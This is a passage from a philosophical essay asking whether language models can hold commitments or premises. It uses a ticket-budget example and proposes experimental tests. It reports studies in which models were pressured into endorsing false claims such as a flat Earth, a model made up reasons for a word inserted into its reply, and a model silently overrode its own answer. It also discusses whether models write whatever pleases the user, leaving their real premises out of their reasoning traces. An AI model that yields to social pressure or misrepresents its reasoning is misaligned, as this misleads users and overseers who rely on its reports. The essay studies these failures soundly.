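Their experiment gives the theory little support. They put 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with four limits on the length of the reasoning, from none to about 2,000 tokens. Fewer than half of the study's 1,368 requests, which also covered a larger model, produced usable responses. Accuracy fell from 73% with light reasoning to 65% with medium reasoning, which they interpret as partial lock-in. But the calibration error, the average difference between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right, fell from 0.104 with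 light reasoning to 0.015 with the longest. The error should have risen if lock-in had dominated. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. That is hard to reconcile with the calibration errors, which can't be smaller than this gap if both come from the same answers.

Hiremath and Hiremath cite repeated mistakes as a sign of lock-in. On one logic question, the model wrongly answered "yes" with full confidence both without reasoning and with light reasoning. But these were separate runs, and the first contained no reasoning that could have locked in the answer. The shared mistake more likely comes from the model's weights. Hiremath and Hiremath also acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* finds that a bad first step lowers final accuracy. This is better evidence that early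 errors persist, though it doesn't show that they become harder to correct as the trace grows.

To test for lock-in directly, an experimenter could give the model the same reason to withdraw a claim at different distances after the claim. For example, the model could read in a user message or a document, after 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens, that tickets cost 18 euros. If the model replaces 408 less often as the distance grows, even though the new price is equally easy to find each time, the claim has become harder to withdraw.

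### Giving up a claim under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, investigated the opposite failure. They tried to talk models out of five well-supported propositions, including that the Earth is round, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They offered no evidence against the propositions themselves. Their tactics included appealing to friendship and trust, arguing that a model only repeats its training data and so can't know anything, using the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticising its style of arguing.

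They counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one. Every model they tested capitulated in at least one way. All eight models available in October 2025 gave in to personal pressure, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026 resisted personal pressure, sometimes explaining why they rejected the user's demand. But these models still gave in to philosophical arguments and criticism of how they argued. They first conceded a general point, for example that their confidence only reflects patterns in training data, and then applied it to the particular claim.

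The results show that such failures occur but don't measure how often, because each model had five attempts at each proposition and one capitulation was enough to count. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people with the same script, so the study can't show that models yield more easily than people do.

The study's two kinds of capitulation, suspending judgement and endorsing a false claim, have different implications for a policy. Someone who takes the sceptical argument seriously has a reason to suspend judgement, but the argument applies to almost everything, including the user's own claims about the shape of the Earth. A model that suspends judgement only about the claim under attack is therefore applying the argument inconsistently. Scepticism also doesn't support the conclusion that the Earth is flat. The study's main results don't separate the two outcomes, so we can't tell how many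 models merely became too cautious and how many endorsed something false.

Pressure to drop a premise can also include a reason to drop it. If the treasurer bought the tickets and insists that they cost 418 euros, her word is evidence of what she paid, and a model might sensibly give up its own figure. Her insistence is no evidence that 24 × 17 is 418. An experimenter can test whether a model responds to this difference by having the same person insist, in the same words, on a price she would know and on the result of a multiplication anyone can check. A model that defers on the price but not on the multiplication is responding to reasons. If it defers on both, its premises last only until someone objects, and it is unclear what its commitment to them amounted to.

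A model may also say what the user wants without changing its premises. The prompts in the study demanded agreement, in one case by telling the model to state the false claim plainly and without caveats. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that the model openly marked as hypothetical, but they recognise that a model may be accommodating the user or following instructions without saying so. After GPT-4o declared the Earth flat, it described horizons as edges and the sun as a lamp circling overhead. They note that this might show the new claim spreading to other answers, as a belief would, but that the model could also be reasoning from a supposition. The description begins with "If the Earth is flat", which fits the second reading.

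The new-question test would help here. Later in the same conversation, the user could ask for the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney, or what time it is in Tokyo when it is noon in Madrid. If the model answers as it would for a round Earth, it agreed with the user only in words and still reasons from its earlier premise. If it plans the flight for a flat Earth, the pressure has changed its premise. The same check works for the ticket bill. If a model agrees under pressure that the tickets cost 418 euros, but then tells the next person to budget 816 for two groups, it is still reasoning from its original figure of 408.

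## What would keep a premising policy in force in a language model

If a model agrees under pressure that the tickets cost 418 euros but then budgets 816 for two groups, which is twice 408, something has kept it reasoning from 408. According to Frankish, people keep reasoning from a premise because they confidently believe they have adopted it and strongly desire to stick to it. It isn't obvious that a language model has a counterpart to either state.

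A policy that rests on two states can fail in two ways. Let c be the system's confidence that it has adopted 408 as a premise, and K the value it attaches to keeping to its premises. Let T be whatever it would gain by departing from 408 this time, such as a user's approval. By the reasoning in the restaurant example, it keeps to 408 when

c × K > T

If K is 4 and T is 3 (both invented values), a c of 0.95 gives a product of 3.8, which is above T, so the policy stays in force. If c falls to 0.5, perhaps because the line about 408 is now thousands of tokens back, the product is 2 and the policy lapses. It also lapses if c stays at 0.95 but K is only 2. We can often tell these failures apart by asking the model which figure it adopted. If it can't give the figure, it has lost track of its commitment. If it correctly answers 408 but then calculates with 418, it has kept track of the commitment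 but isn't motivated to keep it.

### Many beliefs and one desire

In 2024, Frankish tried to be as generous to language models as he could, so he adopted what he calls a shallow theory of belief. On this theory, a system believes a claim if it is disposed to respond in ways that would be appropriate if the claim were true. Deep theories also require internal states that represent the claim and cause the behaviour. Frankish took his standard from Dennett, who holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them lets us predict its behaviour far better than we feasibly could otherwise. Dennett adds that we should attribute nothing richer than the predictions need, so a thermostat may "want" to keep something steady, but it has no beliefs about rooms or boilers.

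ChatGPT 3.5 met this standard in the session about Balzac's wedding in Berdychiv. It named the town, placed the bride there on the same day, and said the town mattered to Balzac because he had married there. Frankish concludes that such systems have millions of beliefs, though he admits that in another trial the model answered "Paris".

Beliefs alone don't produce action, so Frankish also needs to identify a desire that a language model could have. People speak because they want to inform, advise or warn someone, and these wants come from their needs as social creatures that have to keep themselves alive. Language models have no such needs, so he sees no reason to think they want to communicate. He compares them instead to chess computers, whose moves we predict by supposing that they want to play chess, without supposing that they enjoy it. He suggests that a language model, in the same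 way, wants to play the chat game, in which replies should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for instance by asking for fiction or verse.

On this account, the model named Berdychiv because it wanted to play and believed this was a suitable move. It believed that because it believed Balzac had married there. But it did not inform Frankish of anything, because it uses words only to make moves in the game. He calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have plenty of beliefs and hardly any desires.

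Frankish then compares the chat game with superbelief. A person who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, won't eat the crackers. Her premises regulate what she does as well as what she says, and Frankish likens her to a general who plays a war game to decide where to send real troops. He pictures explicit reasoning as the penthouse of a tower, and the more basic abilities it depends on as the floors below. He thinks language models have the explicit reasoning without those more basic abilities.

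### From chatbots to agents

Frankish first presented the argument at a workshop in May 2023, and part of it depended on what chatbots could do then. He wrote that language models shuffle sentences around without putting the results to any further use. This is no longer true of the systems that developers build around them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break an objective into smaller goals, write and debug code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. These agents often write out a plan as a list and then follow it. If an agent handling the group outing writes "24 × 17 = 408", subtracts the voucher and transfers 400 euros to the venue, the calculation has guided its action, as the war game guides the general's.

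Frankish could reply that the payment is another move in a larger game. He already allows instrumental desires that serve the desire to play, and wanting to settle the bill could be one of them. This reply preserves the claim that there is only one basic desire, but it weakens the contrast with people, because an instrumental desire to settle the bill is enough to make the agent act on 408. People would still differ in that their instrumental desires serve their own needs.

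Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about agents. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and current training methods give agents shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. The point about users matters least here, since the organiser can adopt premises while carrying out a task the treasurer gave her. The lack of memory limits how long a policy can last, unless the agent keeps notes, but a policy about one bill need not last long. The shallow tendencies are a more serious problem, because K has no stable value if a change of prompt can switch off an agent's tendency to keep to its premises.

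Language models may not entirely lack the lower levels. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes could read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the experimenters left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model played those games just as well as the others. The model had learned to track the board, so it does some useful processing beneath its text, but this is far from deciding which premises to adopt in light of one's needs.

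Frankish also pointed out that conversations don't change a language model's inner architecture. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar objection by distinguishing what a model stores in its weights from the temporary states that arise as it processes a prompt. These states do respond to examples and corrections. A commitment to a figure for this bill would have to be a temporary state anyway, because the model finished training before anyone planned the outing.

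Frankish recommended building artificial minds by starting with social robots that have needs and goals, and adding explicit reasoning last. Agents built around language models reverse that order. In PRISM's *Keith Frankish*, a podcast episode about conscious AI, he argues that consciousness is a complex set of functions and capacities. He compares it to life, which turned out to need no vital force. This view removes one possible barrier in principle to machine minds, but it doesn't supply the needs and basic abilities he found missing from language models.

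### Would a model believe that it is committed?

In Frankish's 2024 wording, to superbelieve p is to have the basic belief that one has made a commitment to treating p as a premise. His test for basic belief is behavioural and does not rule out beliefs about oneself. He asked ChatGPT about Balzac, not about its own commitments, but the same method would work for both.

The budget example suits this purpose because the price and the premise differ. Suppose a trace says that the tickets cost 408 euros, but that the treasurer wants a margin, "so I'll budget 418". Suppose also that, further on, the model absent-mindedly subtracts the voucher from 408 and budgets 400 for the whole bill. We could then ask:

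- Which ticket figure are you budgeting with? (418)
- Is that what the tickets cost? (No, it includes a margin.)
- Does a total of 400 fit what you decided? (No, it should be 410.)
- If the treasurer no longer wants a margin, do you still have to use 418? (No.)

If a model gave these answers reliably, however we worded the questions, we could predict them by supposing that it believes it has adopted 418 for the budget. By the standard Frankish applied to Balzac, the model would then have that belief.

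Parsimony might favour a simpler explanation. The model may believe that 418 is the right ticket figure for this task, which would predict all four answers without assuming a commitment. This is a better rival than the belief that the text merely contains the words "I'll budget 418". That belief would explain the model's answer to the first question, but the text also contains the total of 400, and knowing that both numbers are there isn't enough to determine which one has to change.

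Frankish faces a similar choice in the Balzac case, where the model's belief might be about Balzac or about the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv". He suspects that both descriptions describe the same pattern in the model's responses, in which case they mean the same thing on a shallow theory. If he accepts that, he can't use the rival description of the budget case to deny that the model has a belief about its commitment.

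Someone else's commitment would make a useful control. Suppose the deputy treasurer writes in the same conversation that she will budget 430 for the tickets. A model that tracks its own commitment should report 430 as her figure and keep calculating with 418. When it finds a total that doesn't fit, it should correct its own total using 418 and leave hers unchanged.

Even a model that passed would need a reason to keep to 418, and the chat game might supply more of one than Frankish recognizes. Contradicting yourself without explanation is uncooperative by human conversational standards, so a system that wants to play the game well should also want, as a means, to keep to what it has said or take it back openly. But that desire would give way whenever agreeing with the user seemed more cooperative. This would fit what Sokol and colleagues found when they talked models out of well-supported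 claims by appealing to friendship and trust. It is also unclear how far conversational standards apply to a trace, which may have no reader.

### Earlier text, trained habits and ownership

An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires does not identify what in the model could produce them. The most obvious candidate is attention to earlier text, since the model has direct access to the line about 408 when it generates later steps.

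Frankish (2013), in *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction*, describes something similar in people. He proposes that when we reason explicitly, we stimulate ourselves with inner speech. Our language system interprets each silent sentence and makes it available to many non-conscious processes at once. A rehearsed statement may then produce a belief, a question may prompt an answer, and an instruction may prompt a decision. Those responses lead to more inner speech, and the cycle repeats.

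A reasoning model also takes its own output as input, so writing a claim could put it into a state that guides later steps. However, Frankish holds that people choose each act of inner speech in light of what they believe and want, including their beliefs about which sequences of thoughts are warranted. The fact that a model's output becomes its input doesn't show that beliefs and desires of this kind direct its steps.

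Attention alone can't explain why a model keeps using one figure rather than another. If the trace reads "the treasurer suggested 418, but the right figure is 408", later steps can attend to both numbers. Similarly, the organiser's notebook reminds her what she decided but doesn't make her care about having decided it.

Training might help keep a premising policy in force by giving a model something attention lacks, a general habit of building on results it has adopted and correcting lines that conflict with them. The habit would be in the weights, and the particular result would be in the text. This resembles Frankish's account of people, in which a general desire and a particular belief together keep a policy in force.

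The test using the margin the model chose for the treasurer can distinguish such a habit from repeated calculation, because no calculation would lead the model back to 10 euros once its earlier reasoning is gone.

A habit of consistency may still be too broad to amount to commitment. A model that continues a story about a crooked ticket seller should keep the seller's false price consistent without adopting it. To have a policy of its own, the model has to separate claims it has adopted from claims that are merely in the text. Markers in the input distinguish the user's turns from the model's, but they don't help if someone else has written a line into the model's turn.

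Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this situation in experiments published in 2025. He put an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model typically said it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the word's activation pattern to the model's processing of the text before its reply, the model tended to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for having said it.

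The inserted word was in the same place in both versions, so the model's answer depended on its state before the word appeared, not only on whose turn the word appeared in. This is some evidence that a model can check what it has "said" against what it was inclined to say. Lindsey stressed that the introspective abilities he found were unreliable and varied with the context. Recognising a word as intended also does not amount to recognising it as a commitment, since a person can mean every word of a supposition and drop it a moment later.

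The finding also matters for edit tests, because a model that retracts or overrides an unlikely line may be treating it as someone else's mistake.

### Carruthers against commitment as belief

In *Conscious thinking*, Peter Carruthers defended the view that some conscious thinking takes place in natural language, and he was sympathetic to Frankish's account as one way this could be true. On that account, a person considers an inner sentence such as "The world is getting warmer, so I must use less fuel", decides to accept it, and so adopts a policy of using it as a premise. Carruthers said we may think of this decision as a kind of virtual belief, because it may have many of the effects of a belief. The sentence would then be part of the belief itself.

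He also held that a sentence counts as a thought, rather than just expressing one, only if it has the causes and effects of that thought without another event with the same content in between. If "The world is getting warmer" makes someone walk to work only because her brain first translates it into a non-verbal thought with the same content, then the sentence just expresses the non-verbal thought that makes her walk.

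Carruthers later turned against treating commitments as beliefs. In *The illusion of conscious will* (2007), he rejects most of the psychologist Daniel Wegner's arguments that conscious will is an illusion, but finds one more promising, which starts from how pervasively people interpret themselves. Theories like Frankish's seem to leave a gap in that argument, because they give conscious reasoning a role in directing action. Carruthers objects that a conscious commitment guides action only through further beliefs and desires, so it isn't itself a belief or a decision. In the restaurant, the premise that spring rolls are fatty changes the order only because Frankish believes he has adopted it and wants to act accordingly. In a post for Oxford University Press, Carruthers says more bluntly that beliefs, goals and decisions are never conscious, and that what we experience as thinking consists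 of images, inner speech and the like, which those hidden states select and manipulate.

Frankish can reply, as he does about the restaurant, that the further states don't compete with the superbelief, because having the superbelief consists in having them. Carruthers can insist that a belief should guide action more directly, but then they disagree only about which states should be called beliefs. That makes little difference to someone reading a trace, because Carruthers's objection, like Levy and Mandelbaum's, doesn't apply to acceptance.

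Carruthers's later view also makes it seem less peculiar for a language model to work out its commitments by reading its own trace. In his essay for the National Humanities Center (2011), he argues that we know our own thoughts in much the same way as we know other people's, by interpretation, though we have more evidence in our own case, including inner speech and visual imagery. (His earlier argument had assumed that conscious thoughts are ones we know without interpreting ourselves.) If he is right, the organiser finds out that she is committed to 408 partly by interpreting what she has said to herself. The model would be doing something similar, with less evidence.

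People who know themselves by interpretation can be wrong about their commitments, and so could a model. When Lindsey planted evidence that a model had intended a word, the model accepted the word as its own and explained it. A forged line in the organiser's own handwriting might mislead her in the same way.

### Role-play and unstable behaviour

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this reading, a line such as "I'll budget 418" expresses a commitment of the character, and the system that plays the character has no commitments.

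They illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. A chatbot may answer each question consistently without having chosen an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

The example is strong evidence against a commitment when the model hasn't written down its object. However, a reasoning model could begin by writing "My object is a teapot" in its trace. If it then named the teapot every time someone regenerated the last reply, the written line would have settled a choice that was open before. The same is true of the treasurer's unstated margin.

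When an agent pays a bill, its character's premise determines how much money leaves the account. An auditor therefore has to track that premise even if, as a defender of the role-play reading can say, the character and not the system has settled on the teapot. The reading does show how fragile a premising policy could be. A user who asks the model to play someone careless with money may end all of the careful character's commitments at once, without giving a reason to withdraw any of them.

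Goldstein and Levinstein credit Shanahan and others with a related worry, which they consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a question's wording can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by whatever means are available. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the answers, and the model would then sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

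A premising policy needs only the reply about separate sessions, because the model and the text of one conversation can together keep the policy in force. Appealing to a hidden goal would make traces much harder to use. If a model writes whatever pleases its reader, "24 × 17 = 408" is evidence of what it expects the reader to like, and its real premises may not be in the trace.

Neither reply helps if behaviour is unstable within a single conversation. *Deflating Deflationism* urges care with such failures, since a failure counts against an ability only if lacking the ability is the best explanation of it. For example, models have struggled to count the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. People who know the story of Noah will often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind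 Moses took on the Ark, even though they still believe that it was Noah.

When a model switches from 408 to 418 after several thousand tokens, an experimenter should first check whether the model can still retrieve the earlier line. If a reminder such as "use the ticket total you worked out" brings it back to 408, the model probably had trouble retrieving the figure. If it repeats the line correctly and still uses 418, trouble with retrieval is no longer a good explanation. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise call for research into how stable a model's plans are when the prompt changes, and they regard it as an open question whether models have robust dispositions to act.

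### Belief without a particular architecture

All these objections assume that it matters what produces the model's behaviour. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that it doesn't matter for belief. On his view, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to call them hideous, avoid wearing them, think less of a friend's taste for buying them, feel revulsion on seeing them, and so on. An alien with all these dispositions would share the belief, however strange its brain. He compares beliefs to personality traits, since being an extravert means tending to act and feel in certain ways, whatever in the brain produces those tendencies.

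The feelings raise a difficulty for machines, because Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience is part of what we care about when we attribute beliefs. He therefore introduces "belief*", with an asterisk, for systems that have the other dispositions but may not be conscious. A language model has the belief* that p if it:

- consistently states p when someone asks about it directly;
- often states p, or things consistent with it, when p is relevant to something else it is writing;
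- rarely denies p, denies what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know;
- commonly draws conclusions from p when they matter to what it is about to write;
- keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against p.

Schwitzgebel judges that current models do not generally meet these conditions, partly because they don't consistently remember their earlier commitments. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, worked out that the atomic number must be 27, said that this was iron, then listed the elements correctly and concluded that the answer was cobalt. It never acknowledged changing its answer, so in the terms of the edit test this was a silent override. He concedes that models do much better with widely shared knowledge, such as the capital of France, and that the situation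 is changing fast. His examples also predate the models developers offer now.

The conditions for belief* overlap with those for a premising policy, but only a policy requires something to keep it in force. A model that correctly multiplied 24 by 17 every time could have the belief* that the tickets cost 408 without having a policy. So even if we accept Schwitzgebel's view, a policy still needs a state that sustains it. His view does suggest that we can look for that state in the model's behaviour instead of examining the network's internals. Frankish should agree, because the belief and desire that sustain a policy are basic states, which he also understands as dispositions.

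Someone with a policy of eating a biscuit at four o'clock would eat one even on a day when he didn't fancy it, whereas Frankish's biscuit eater would not. An equivalent test for a model needs a case where its premise is inconvenient but still sound. Suppose the group has 425 euros and the model has decided to budget 418 for the tickets, or 410 after the voucher, which leaves 15 euros. A user who badly wants ice cream for everyone asks whether the group can afford it at 20 euros. If the model goes back to 408 without comment, or 400 after the voucher, it finds 25 euros left and can say yes. If it says that the ice cream doesn't fit the budget, or asks whether the treasurer would give up the margin, it has kept to its premise when dropping it would have been easier.
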